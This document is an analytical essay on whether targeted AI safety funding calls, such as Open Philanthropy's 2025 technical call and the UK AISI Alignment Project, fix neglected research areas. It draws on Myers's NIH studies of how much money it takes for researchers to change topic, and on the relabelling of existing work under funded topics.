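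The people who ran the programme attributed those totals to having too few grantmakers and too few strong grants ready to fund, rather than to the field's main funder overlooking technical research. Before the call opened, Peter Favaloro, who was building a new grantmaking team, wrote in a forum comment that a shortage of grantmakers, caused partly by the difficulty of hiring technical people, had held the programme back for a year or two. He added in brackets that when staff had tried to find out what they were missing, they had been "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants turned up.

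The two halves of Favaloro's comment imply different remedies. If good proposals are waiting for someone to read them, the funder needs more readers, but if there are few good proposals, extra readers won't help until someone persuades researchers to write more. The surprise may also partly result from the staff shortage, because a team too busy to investigate its applications has little time to look for projects that nobody has sent in.

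Berger confirmed the trouble with hiring, including a failed search for a senior outsider to lead the work. He added that the organisation had been disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. On that view, it spent little because it judged that more money would do little good. Berger came to think that staff had been too slow to revise that judgement as AI systems improved, which is the closest of these explanations to an oversight.

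Staff numbers don't fully explain how much the programme gave. According to a footnote in the 2023 post, the programme gave considerably more in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, with fewer full-time staff. Grant size also matters, because one person can approve a few large grants faster than three people can approve dozens of small ones.

In Berger's account, the main change by 2025 was that AI safety research had become more tractable. He wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that better AI systems had made safety experiments more productive, and that progress now depended more on money and talent than on finding a useful line of research. In the formula V/x, he was saying that V had gone up. The marginal return can then rise even while spending grows, which gives a funder good reason to put more into an area that is getting less neglected every year.

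### An experiment on demand

Open Philanthropy described the call as partly an experiment to learn how much demand there was for safety funding, and asked people to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant. For example, someone might apply for money to set up a university lab while still considering a job in industry.

Asking for a 300-word form was a sensible way to find people the staff had never heard of. But the number of forms would overstate how many applicants were serious, because each form took little effort and people could send in as many as they liked. Better measures of demand would be how many full proposals met the funder's standard, how much money they needed, and how many successful applicants accepted it.

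A call also creates some of the demand for funding. Mendel wrote that grantmakers "don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them", and that he spends most of his time trying to get better ones. In his best example, from around the time he joined in late 2024, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for the computing in one experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and after several conversations gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to attempt something ambitious in software verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. They later founded a company, Theorem.

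Mendel reports that Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. This is one case, which the grantmaker chose and described in a recruiting post. Still, a survey of demand before those conversations would have recorded Gross's project as a request for $10,000, which shows why "few shovel-ready projects" is an unreliable sign of what a field could do with money.

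Most of the public evidence on what the experiment found comes from a job advert published in late 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025) said that researchers had shown "substantial interest" throughout the year. The team's three grantmakers were having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. With more staff, the team hoped to reopen the call periodically and perhaps keep it open permanently.

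That sounds very different from Favaloro's comment about a year earlier. The call may have brought in good projects that the funder hadn't known about, or prompted researchers to design new ones. The field was also growing, and a team that meant to spend more may have judged proposals less strictly. A "promising" proposal is not necessarily excellent and ready to start, and job adverts are written to make the work sound urgent. Demand was probably larger than staff had thought before the call, but the advert includes no figure.

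### Where the grants went

Berger reported that technical safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, "across more than 200 grants", and that the call "helped" cause the increase. The average grant was therefore below $800,000. He did not say how much of the money, or how many of the grants, came through the call. The total also includes grants to the funder's existing grantees, some of which, such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, receive general support that doesn't depend on a list of topics.

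The letter, Mendel's post and the job advert do not give the number of applications, the share that succeeded or a breakdown by area. Individual recipients sometimes announce their own grants. Granted AI's *AI safety research attracts funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025) carries an engineering college's notice that its computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants through the call, but one recipient's grants don't show how staff divided the budget.

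Anyone who wants to work out how the money was split among the 21 areas could start with Open Philanthropy's grants database. Its entries list a recipient, a sum and a purpose, such as $356,000 to FutureSearch for research on automating the writing of forecasting questions. Someone would have to assign each grant to an area by hand, and many would fit several, since staff acknowledged that the areas overlap. Berger also warned in March 2025 that the database gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work, because it generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the funds. Across all causes, other donors provided about 15% of the total in 2024, and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025.

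Even a perfect list of grants would not show whether the stars worked. Suppose that starred areas, 38% of the areas listed, received 60% of the money. If they also attracted 60% of the good proposals, the stars may have influenced applicants, but reviewers did not favour starred topics. If the same topics were already getting 60% of the funder's money in 2024, the stars may have changed nothing. Telling these cases apart would require the applications in each area, the reviewers' scores and the earlier grants. The scores matter most for judging whether the call corrected a shortage, since that depends on how good the weakest funded proposals were.

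Without those figures, nobody outside the organisation can tell whether the call moved money into neglected areas or whether daggered areas lost out. A high bar might have excluded good conceptual work, or there might have been little of it to fund.

### Can the call take credit for the growth?

The call coincided with a steep rise in spending, which continued long after it closed. If the technical grants in Berger's letter all fall within the broader total that Coefficient Giving publishes, the figures break down as follows:

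| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | $46 million | $157 million | 3.4 times |
| Everything else in the broader total | $122 million | $194 million | 1.6 times |
| Technical safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | 2.1 times |

Technical research grew about twice as fast as the rest, as one would expect if the call made a difference. The exact ratio is uncertain because the organisation's own figures for technical grants in 2024 range from $40 million to about $50 million. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the funder had already decided to expand technical research in particular. Favaloro was hiring for it before the call opened.

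The planned $40 million would cover a little over a third of the $111 million rise. Open Philanthropy may well have spent more, since staff had said they could go substantially above that amount. But some of the projects funded through the call would have found money elsewhere, or their applicants would have reached the same grantmakers by email.

Mendel emphasises staff instead. His team tripled in size over the year and made about three times as many grants, and he thinks the quality per dollar stayed about the same. His explanation conflicts with Berger's less than it seems to, because the new grantmakers wrote the call and read the replies, and without a call they would have had fewer proposals to read. Most likely, the organisation decided to spend more, hired people to do it, and used the call to find projects for them to fund. The call then helped the money go out sooner and reach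 people whom staff would not otherwise have found, though how much it helped is unknown.

The call may have had a lasting effect on how Open Philanthropy approves grants. Berger wrote that the organisation changed its approval process so that the team could move faster on this call, and that other teams were considering something similar. By September 2026, a typical grant in AI safety or biosecurity needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving credits this to a project in spring 2026 and does not mention the call, so any link between the two changes is a guess.

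It is much harder to credit the call with the rise in giving in 2026, when the organisation expected to commit over $1 billion. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. In March, after the call's grants had been made, Berger had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time starting organisations that could use more money later. He was well placed to foresee a rise this large if the call had made one likely.

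Coefficient Giving offers other reasons for the later growth. Its leaders now think that transformative AI may arrive sooner, and they expect a wave of new donors, so they want organisations to be large enough to use that money well. Grants have also become far bigger. Most of its AI and biosecurity grants over $20 million date from 2026. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new group led by Geoffrey Irving that works on rigorous alignment research. That is 32 times the top of the 2025 call's usual range and slightly more than the team's entire technical budget for that year. Staff have also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

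### From topics to founders

A call for proposals works best where researchers already know how to do the work. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI governance, wrote in December 2025 that most activities that would help with advanced AI had no significant project behind them (lukeprog, 2025, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*). His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. He attributed these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications. The technical team, by contrast, was turning away proposals for lack of time.

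The funder responded by looking for people to start the missing projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff explained that by May 2026 they had closed an open call to spend more time identifying gaps, finding founders and helping them begin. Berger argues that this slower work can make much larger grants possible later, once the organisations exist to absorb them.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving made its search public through *Project Tailwind*, which invites founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. The project also uses talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days. Its page describes top talent as the bottleneck. Tailwind offers to back people who will build institutions, rather than giving researchers a list of questions as the 2025 call did.

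Unlike the 2025 call, Tailwind is also openly based on a claim of neglect. Its page describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns" and compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, which have accident investigators, trial regulators and independent auditors. The comparison is a good reason to think that such bodies would be useful, but it doesn't establish that a philanthropy can create them. Governments gave many of the older bodies legal powers, and an investigator who can't demand records may learn only what a company chooses to share. For each proposed institution, the funder would need to ask whether it is missing because nobody has tried to build it or because it could not do its job without legal powers.

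## What did the UK Alignment Project fund after calling some areas underrated?

In July 2025, more than a year before Project Tailwind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, which listed the technical research that a new fund would support. AISI staff wrote that they had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI therefore took the first two steps of the loop itself, making the claim of neglect and issuing the call in the same document.

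The agenda's introduction gives no count of papers, staff or grants to support the claim. "Underrates" also describes other people's judgement rather than their spending. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, made a broader claim in the government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, calling alignment as a whole "under-resourced". Someone could accept Irving's claim and still think researchers divide their effort sensibly among the areas within alignment.

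AISI posted the agenda on a forum that alignment researchers read. A later copy on its website, *Our priority research areas*, has the same structure but lacks the sentence about underrated areas, so an economist or cryptographer who read only that copy would not have seen the claim. The claim probably did more to shape AISI's list than to persuade newcomers to apply.

### An agenda for outsiders

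AISI wanted projects on either of two problems. One is control. The other is designing systems that don't try to do dangerous things in the first place, which AISI calls alignment. Staff sorted their questions under eleven disciplines and methods, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
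4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Post-training and elicitation (the later stages of training, and ways to bring out what a model can do)
11. AI control

Open Philanthropy had arranged most of its 2025 call by safety problem, such as backdoors or unlearning, which suits people who already know the field. AISI's arrangement let a complexity theorist read one page and skip the other ten, and staff advised people to read it that way. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

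Complexity theorists are an example of outsiders who might have something to offer. They study interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a far more powerful prover. With well-chosen questions, the verifier can catch a false claim that it could not have checked alone. People who supervise an AI system more capable than themselves are in a similar position. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the project's advisers, helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s.

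If other fields have useful tools that nobody has tried on alignment, the first few projects could have a high marginal return. But an area may also be small because its tools are poorly suited to alignment. For example, a complexity theorist needs a precise statement of what the prover claims, and "this system does what its users want" is hard to state precisely.

Some areas on the list were already getting attention. Interpretability accounted for 19 of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues had counted. Open Philanthropy's call, which closed to new applicants three months before AISI's opened, had covered control evaluations and seven areas of model transparency. The claim that areas were underrated is more plausible for the theoretical ones. Only two of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas were about predicting a model's behaviour from first principles, and its staff had marked new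 ideas for aligning superintelligence with a dagger. AISI may also have meant that particular questions within interpretability and control were underrated.

Some sections of the agenda are much more detailed than others. The Alignment Project warned readers not to take this as a sign of importance, because much of the difference came from what AISI's own teams and collaborators had worked on. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, concern scalable oversight, or ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors. One such method is debate, which Irving helped invent, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge.

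Staff expertise had influenced Open Philanthropy's list in the same way. A warning only partly removes the effect, because a detailed section gives applicants more to build on, which may lead to better proposals. AISI hoped to expand the thinner sections in later versions.

AISI was also willing to fund work that wasn't on its list if it addressed either of the two problems. It suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Someone could win a grant for a topic that a leading company already considered a priority, so AISI may not have thought every area it funded was underrated.

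### From £15 million to £27 million

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. Its first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic and two British public research funders. Researchers could get up to £1 million each. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and private investors were to put money into companies that sell alignment tools.

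The £15 million was a large sum for this kind of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it, at about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, which provides most of Transformer's funding, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. That category was narrow, and Open Philanthropy's grants for all technical safety work in 2024 totalled $46 million. The new fund was also much smaller than the £59 million programme run by ARIA, one of its backers.

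In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several other funders joined the project. They added another £12 million, including £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI.

OpenAI's explanation of its gift suggests why companies might neglect some valuable research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. It also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stop improving. A company that relies on those methods has less reason to pay its own staff to prepare for that possibility.

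OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in what researchers conclude about their systems. OpenAI said that its money did not influence how the fund selects projects and only increased the number of vetted projects it could support. AISI's rules allow funders more influence than OpenAI described, because each funder in the coalition may review and score applications by its own criteria.

The Canadian awards show how a backer's priorities can affect the portfolio. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the research organisation's contribution supports four Canadian projects with up to $165,000 a year each. All four project leaders already held CIFAR research chairs. They may have been the best people for the work, but a preference for Canadian researchers has nothing to do with whether an area is underrated.

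Official pages differ on whether £27 million was the total available or the amount awarded. AISI's February announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, calls it the "total funding available", and the government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, likewise describes money "now available". But a later version of the project's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, reports that over £27 million "were awarded" to over 60 projects in the first round.

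The February figure of £27 million was the size of the fund, since it adds the £15 million at launch to the £12 million in new pledges. Most of it probably went to the first round, because sixty grants from £27 million would average £450,000, well within the fund's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's remark about vetted projects also suggests that the new money paid for proposals AISI already had.

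Even so, AISI was planning a second round when it announced the £27 million, and may have meant to keep some of the money for that round. The later wording could also be a careless rewrite of the earlier one. The £27 million figure is reliable as the size of the fund, but without the size of each award, it is only the likely total of the grants.

### How AISI chose 60 projects

Applicants first sent up to 500 words on the problem they wanted to solve, 500 on results and timing, and 200 on the budget. They also had to choose the area of the agenda that best fitted their proposal. More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

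AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with an AISI research sponsor to improve the plan, a stage the guidance said would take four weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 got grants, about 60% of the shortlist and less than 8% of all applications.

The guidance lists five criteria for the first stage:

- Relevance to the fund's goals, which includes filling gaps in knowledge
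- Feasibility
- Innovation
- Practical use
- A team and budget likely to deliver

None of these criteria covers whether an area gets too little money or attention. Neglect affected which proposals were chosen mainly through the agenda, because reviewers particularly welcomed proposals that matched it. The last criterion may have worked against some of the newcomers AISI hoped to attract, since it includes a team's expertise and track record. A junior researcher changing fields would find that standard harder to meet than a famous economist, who can meet it without having written about alignment.

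### What the published awards show

AISI's announcement lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields of the 60 projects, but it doesn't break down the projects or the money by agenda area. Descriptions of eight projects allow a rough, partial breakdown. AISI described three of them, and Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* described two. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, described another two, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany described one. The areas in this table are the closest matches to those descriptions and may differ from the ones applicants chose.

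| Project | Leaders | Closest agenda area | Earlier alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that separates proposing ideas from checking them | LawZero | Complexity theory, in part | Yes |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economic and game theory | None mentioned |
| More predictable training | Silverstein and Ganguli | Learning theory | Yes, for Ganguli |
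| A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned AI | Van Roy | Learning theory | Not stated |
| What data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences | Duchi, Johari and Van Roy | Learning theory or economic theory | Not stated |
| Correcting misbehaviour that emerges after deployment | Kong | Post-training | Not stated |
| Estimating the risk of rare failures | Jiang | Probabilistic methods | Not stated |
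| Whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping | Benchmark design and evaluation | Not stated |

Six of the eight projects fit best in the first five areas, which are the theoretical end of the agenda. The claim of neglect was most plausible there, so we would expect this pattern if AISI acted on the claim. But eight projects are too few to show how AISI divided the money, and they are not a random sample. AISI picked three of them to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and the other five come from institutions that chose to publicise their grants. Sorting AISI's full list of recipients by area would be a much better test.

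The table is even less useful for judging how many recipients were new to alignment, since "not stated" means only that the announcement didn't include this information. It does show that a recipient's discipline is a poor guide to whether they were new. Surya Ganguli, for example, had received money from an earlier Open Philanthropy call for alignment research, under the heading of interpretability. Counting everyone outside computer science as a newcomer would exaggerate how many people the fund had brought into alignment.

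LawZero was not a newcomer either. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, though AISI did not mention this when it announced the grant. AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction, and separate reviewers assessed the proposals, so Bengio's seat on the board doesn't show that he had any part in the decision. But because of his role, the grant is weak evidence that the fund was reaching people the field had overlooked.

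### An economic theory of AI oversight

The project led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT comes closest to what AISI said it wanted. Both are economists known for work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to behave in a desired way. For example, an auction can be designed so that bidders do best by stating honestly what an item is worth to them. Information design is the study of who should learn what, and when.

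Bergemann, Morris and colleagues plan to model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs this creates. They will also study "memory design", which uses developers' ability to decide what an AI system remembers and to make it forget. For example, an overseer could ask a system the same question many times under different conditions, without it remembering its earlier answers, and compare the responses, which is impossible with a human employee.

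Economists have spent decades developing the theory of mechanism design, so applying it to AI may bring progress with little new work. The main doubt is whether the theory suits AI models, since it usually assumes that participants pursue consistent goals and respond sensibly to incentives. Rules that work for such participants may fail for a model whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request.

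### More predictable training

Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, and Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. Many different settings of those numbers could give a large model a similarly low error rate, and developers can't easily predict which one an optimiser will find. If some settings produce an aligned model and others don't, the one the optimiser finds determines whether the model is aligned.

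Most optimisers behave like a ball that rolls downhill, loses speed and settles in a valley. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed one called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball loses no energy and keeps moving. Mathematicians can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. The project will first test whether the method works at a meaningful scale, including whether changing one component of the models speeds up training. Silverstein and Ganguli will then ask whether this predictability gives developers some control, for example to favour complex, aligned solutions over simpler, misaligned ones.

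The second part is the stronger candidate for public money. Companies have commercial reasons to want faster training, and might pay for that work if early results were promising. They have less reason to study which solutions are aligned. The second part also depends on the unproven idea that aligned and misaligned solutions differ in some property the optimiser can detect.

### What do 800 applications show?

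A large response could mean that researchers already had good projects and lacked only money, which would support the claim of neglect. It could also mean that the offer of up to £1 million led people to think of new projects.

Some demand was clearly unmet. Applicants had only six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September, and many probably adapted ideas they already had. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether applicants rejected by two earlier AISI programmes could resubmit the same application, so at least some of them seem to have had proposals ready.

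The stronger evidence is OpenAI's remark that its gift would pay for more vetted projects. If every grant were the average size and the whole £27 million went to the first round, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of the 60. On those assumptions, AISI had about 27 more projects that it considered good enough but could not have funded from the original money. Open Philanthropy's staff, by contrast, had earlier been surprised to find few excellent projects ready for funding. AISI may have found more by asking different people, or it may have accepted proposals that Open Philanthropy would have rejected.

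The offer of funding also created some of the demand for it. AISI had invited people who had never thought about alignment, and any of them who applied can't have had an alignment project waiting for funds. The first form was short, so a speculative application took little effort, and some applicants may have relabelled work they were already doing.

The figure of 800 is therefore a poor measure of how much good research was going unfunded. The 42 countries are also poor evidence of how widely good proposals were spread, because the 60 successful projects are in only eight countries, according to the government's press release. The shortlist is an imperfect measure too, because each place on it required weeks of a sponsor's time and staff numbers may have limited its length.

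Reviewers' scores would be more useful, especially for the 41 shortlisted proposals that got no funding. If the best of those were nearly as good as the weakest funded projects, another few million pounds would have done about as much good as the last few million. AISI presumably also knows how many applications each area received, because every applicant had to pick one. If theoretical areas drew many weak proposals and few strong ones, that would count against the claim that researchers underrated them.

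Even a high score can't show additionality, the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. AISI's earlier Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered up to £200,000 per project, was for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to AISI's *Grants*. None of the Alignment Project's five criteria covers this. Applicants can exaggerate, but asking them about additionality could at least have separated those who needed money to begin from those who wanted it to expand.

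### The second round

In February 2026 AISI said that applications for the next round would open that summer, but it now appears to have dropped the round. It later wrote on the project's home page, "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. AISI gives no reason there and announces no new priorities. A second round would have been a natural time to fill in the thinner parts of the agenda and to say which areas the first 60 grants had made less neglected.

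By then Irving was leading Resolution, the nonprofit that Coefficient Giving backed with $160 million. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates Resolution's founding to June 2026 and the announcement of the grant to July. The grant, Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, consists of $108 million plus $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing the group needs. The $108 million alone is about three times the Alignment Project's whole fund.

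The Alignment Project spread its money over 60 teams and tried to interest other disciplines. Resolution plans to work on some of the same subjects, but by bringing leading researchers together, paying them well, and using AI to do part of the theoretical work. In *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution argues that universities and small nonprofits are doing good theoretical work, but at "academic speed", which is too slow to keep up with the companies.

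A small part of the grant will go to outside research and shared services for the field, but Resolution has not offered to replace the missing round. Neither organisation's announcement links Irving's new role to AISI's change of plan, and the fund may simply have run out of money.

Most of the first projects are too recent to have shown much, so AISI's decision to stop is not evidence that the areas are no longer underrated. The ELLIS Institute's grant lasts two years and pays for five full-time researchers. Kong and Jiang have money for one year, with an option for a second. Economists and statisticians have other subjects to return to, so unless another funder supports them, some could leave before anyone knows whether their work on alignment was worth continuing.

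## Does targeted money change what researchers do, or what they call it?

A grant can lead researchers to take up a new topic or to describe their existing work in the funder's words. Relabelled work adds just as many papers to the area's total as new work does. Some of the economists and statisticians with Alignment Project grants may have barely changed what they study, and others may return to their old subjects when the money runs out.

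How often researchers actually change what they study depends partly on how hard it is for them to switch. In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) measured this difficulty in American medical research and found that scientists want a great deal of money to move even slightly away from their past work.

### Requests for neglected research

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), an American government agency, is the world's largest single funder of medical research. Scientists can propose almost any topic, but the NIH also issues requests for applications on particular subjects. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) studied requests that each set aside roughly $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as therapy for opioid abuse or childhood brain tumours.

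Many of these requests stem from claims of neglect. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers reports that NIH staff used requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. Thomas Insel, director of the agency's mental health institute, said one of their purposes was to open up "relatively neglected" fields. Members of Congress also ask for research on particular diseases. After the 2016–17 Zika outbreak, they asked for work on that virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request that covered many other pathogens.

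Some gaps may exist because scientists find the subject unappealing. In that case, Myers's estimates include the money needed to overcome that dislike, and moving scientists to a topic they had merely overlooked would cost less. Pressure from Congress could bias the estimates downward, since lobbyists tend to favour diseases where research looks promising.

### The distance between two topics

Myers needed a number for how far a scientist would have to move. He used an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine, which scores how similar two documents are by the topics they share:

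similarity of two documents = sum, over all topics, of (topic's weight in one × topic's weight in the other)

A topic's weight rises with the number of times it appears in the document and is proportional to √(1/frequency), where frequency is how common the topic is in the literature. Other things being equal, sharing a topic with a frequency of one in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to two documents' similarity as sharing one with a frequency of one in 100. Two papers therefore score as close if they both discuss a rare virus, but not just because they both mention cells.

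Myers compared each scientist's past publications with the text of each request and, for those who applied, with the new application.

Most scientists choose new projects close to their previous work. In one of Myers's illustrations, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Myers gives three plausible next projects, spaced one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely a set of numbers spreads) apart on his scale: a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, a DNA vaccine for a monkey virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. An outsider might consider projects one standard deviation apart to be the same kind of research.

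### What a change of direction costs

Myers then looked at who applied. His data contain about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request, and the average chance that the scientist applied was about one in 1,800. He measured how that chance varied with the money on offer and with the scientist's distance from the topic, and from this he inferred how much money it took to make up for a given distance.

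Competition complicates the inference. A large pot attracts other applicants, which puts some people off, so scientists can seem less interested in money than they are. Myers dealt with this in four steps:

1. He estimated each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the pot, the similarity of the topic and other features of the request.
2. He used that estimate to predict how likely every scientist was to enter every competition.
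3. He added up the predictions for everyone else, which gave the number of rivals a scientist could expect.
4. He estimated the chance of applying again, this time with expected rivals in the model.

In one version of the model, allowing for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%. The effect was still small. In his lecture slides, Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, puts the "elasticity of science" at about 0.1, which means that a 10% rise in expected funding induces a change in topic of about 1%. He has also expressed the cost in two other ways:

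- Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the 2018 abstract that Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints.
- A scientist would expect roughly $4 million before making a 30% change of direction. Myers says changes of that size are common in the data, but the sum is much larger than any of the NIH's usual grants.

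The fourfold figure refers to expected funding, so if the odds of winning were half as good as elsewhere, the grant itself would have to be eight times as large.

A request for applications attracts few scientists beyond those already working near its topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, the journal's publisher, says that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic affects the decision to apply roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile.

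Myers had a second way to measure how hard it is to change topic. If it were easy, scientists would enter any better-paid competition until its expected reward fell to the level available elsewhere. But targeted grants kept an advantage. In one comparison with similar ordinary grants, their first-year awards were about 8% larger, and Myers reports that applicants were also more likely to win. The remaining advantage reflects the difficulty of changing topic, though it would also include anything else scientists dislike about targeted competitions.

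Scientists who change subjects may need new equipment, and a single piece of laboratory apparatus often costs more than $100,000. They also lose the use of specialised knowledge, and many like the subject they chose.

### Were the targeted grants worth it?

Myers compared applicants who won grants with those who didn't to find out what the grants achieved. Better scientists win more often and would have published more anyway, so a plain comparison would mislead. But the NIH judges each proposal against others in the same branch of science, then funds it from the budget of an institute that deals with a disease. Two equally good proposals can therefore have different chances of being funded because one institute has less to spend.

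Myers used those accidents of budgeting to compare applicants who won targeted grants with those who lost. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the aims of the request. Targeted grants produced at least as many papers as ordinary ones. In the published abstract, Myers suggests that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants. He found no clear difference in the standing of the journals where the two groups published.

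A funder could therefore pay a lot to move researchers to the neglected topic and still get good value. But these results are based on counts of papers, which cannot show whether the topic was worth moving to.

Myers has given conflicting accounts of how long the change lasts. In 2019 he wrote that both the extra papers and the new direction faded after four to five years. In his 2024 slides he answered "yes" to the question of whether redirections persist. The charts in his appendix cover only five years, so "persist" may mean that the effect lasts for most of that period. Four or five years is still longer than most grants in the two AI safety calls, so someone who stayed that long would be working on the topic well after the money ran out.

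### From medical laboratories to AI safety

Average grants from both funders were far below $4 million, so if AI researchers were as reluctant to change topics as the scientists Myers studied, the two calls would mostly have attracted people already working close to the funded topics.

AI researchers can probably change topics more easily than the scientists Myers studied. Someone who studies jailbreaks can switch to control evaluations with the same models, computers and programming skills. Many AI researchers are also earlier in their careers. In Myers's productivity data, the average applicant for a targeted grant had about 17 papers as first or last author, and only a fifth of applicants were new investigators. A doctoral student choosing a first topic has much less to give up, and Myers's estimate doesn't cover that choice.

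On the other hand, an AI engineer may be comparing a grant with a company salary, which the medical scientists were not. The Alignment Project also invited people whose fields are much further from alignment than one virologist's work is from another's. Differences in wording can be a poor measure of how far researchers have moved. A text-matching program would rate Bergemann and Morris's project on incentives for AI systems as very different from their earlier papers, yet they are using methods they have used for decades.

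Myers limits his conclusions to requests on the scale the NIH used at the time, when scientists could easily apply for an ordinary grant instead. A safety nonprofit that depends on Coefficient Giving has fewer alternatives, so it may follow that funder's list of topics for less money than Myers's figures suggest.

*Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares the European Union's research programmes with NIH programmes, using both descriptions of funded projects and the papers that followed. Strategic funding clearly changed the mix of projects but had a more moderate effect on the papers. The study attributes the difference to structural constraints on how researchers produce health knowledge.

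A less flattering explanation is that applicants described their projects in the programme's language and then did something closer to their usual work. The study's conclusions don't settle how much each explanation contributes. Computer experiments on AI face fewer practical obstacles than studies of patients, so constraints would be a weaker explanation if AI safety papers also drifted back towards their authors' old subjects.

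A funder can make it easier for researchers to change subjects by paying for the change itself. Myers wrote in 2019 that he knew of no grant whose only purpose was to let scientists change their laboratory's focus. A 2025 NIH funding notice comes fairly close. It bars applicants from including preliminary data, which people new to a subject rarely have, and requires a separate attachment describing their change of direction.

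### Old work under a new name

Relabelling means describing work already under way in the words of a funded topic. This is far easier for a researcher than switching to that topic, so we expect more relabelling where switching is hard.

Nanotechnology is the standard example. Drexler and others had imagined building tiny machines from individual atoms, including robots that would swim through the blood and kill cancer cells. According to the short news report *"Nano" a gigantic label* (2003), scientists were instead doing chemistry, biology and materials science at a small scale. Mark Ratner, who wrote an introduction to the field, said they were using the name nano and "dressing (their research) up".

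Ratner knew the field well, but his remark doesn't show how many papers were old work, or whether their authors were after money. Part of the dispute is about what counts as nanotechnology. Many chemists had worked for years on things between 1 and 100 nanometres across and were entitled to the name if it covers anything of that size, but hardly anyone was doing nanotechnology if it means building machines atom by atom.

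The choice of search term can affect paper counts even more than the relabelling does. For 1986 to 1995, a broad search of the Science Citation Index for nano-related work found 912 records, while a search for "nanotechnology" found 82. Someone who used the narrow term at first and the broad one later could report an elevenfold rise even if no new papers had been published.

Suppose an area of AI safety has 100 papers one year and 160 the next, but 40 of the 160 continue work that the same people were already doing under another name. The number of papers grows by 60%, but only 20 of the 60 added papers reflect additional work, so real growth is 20%.

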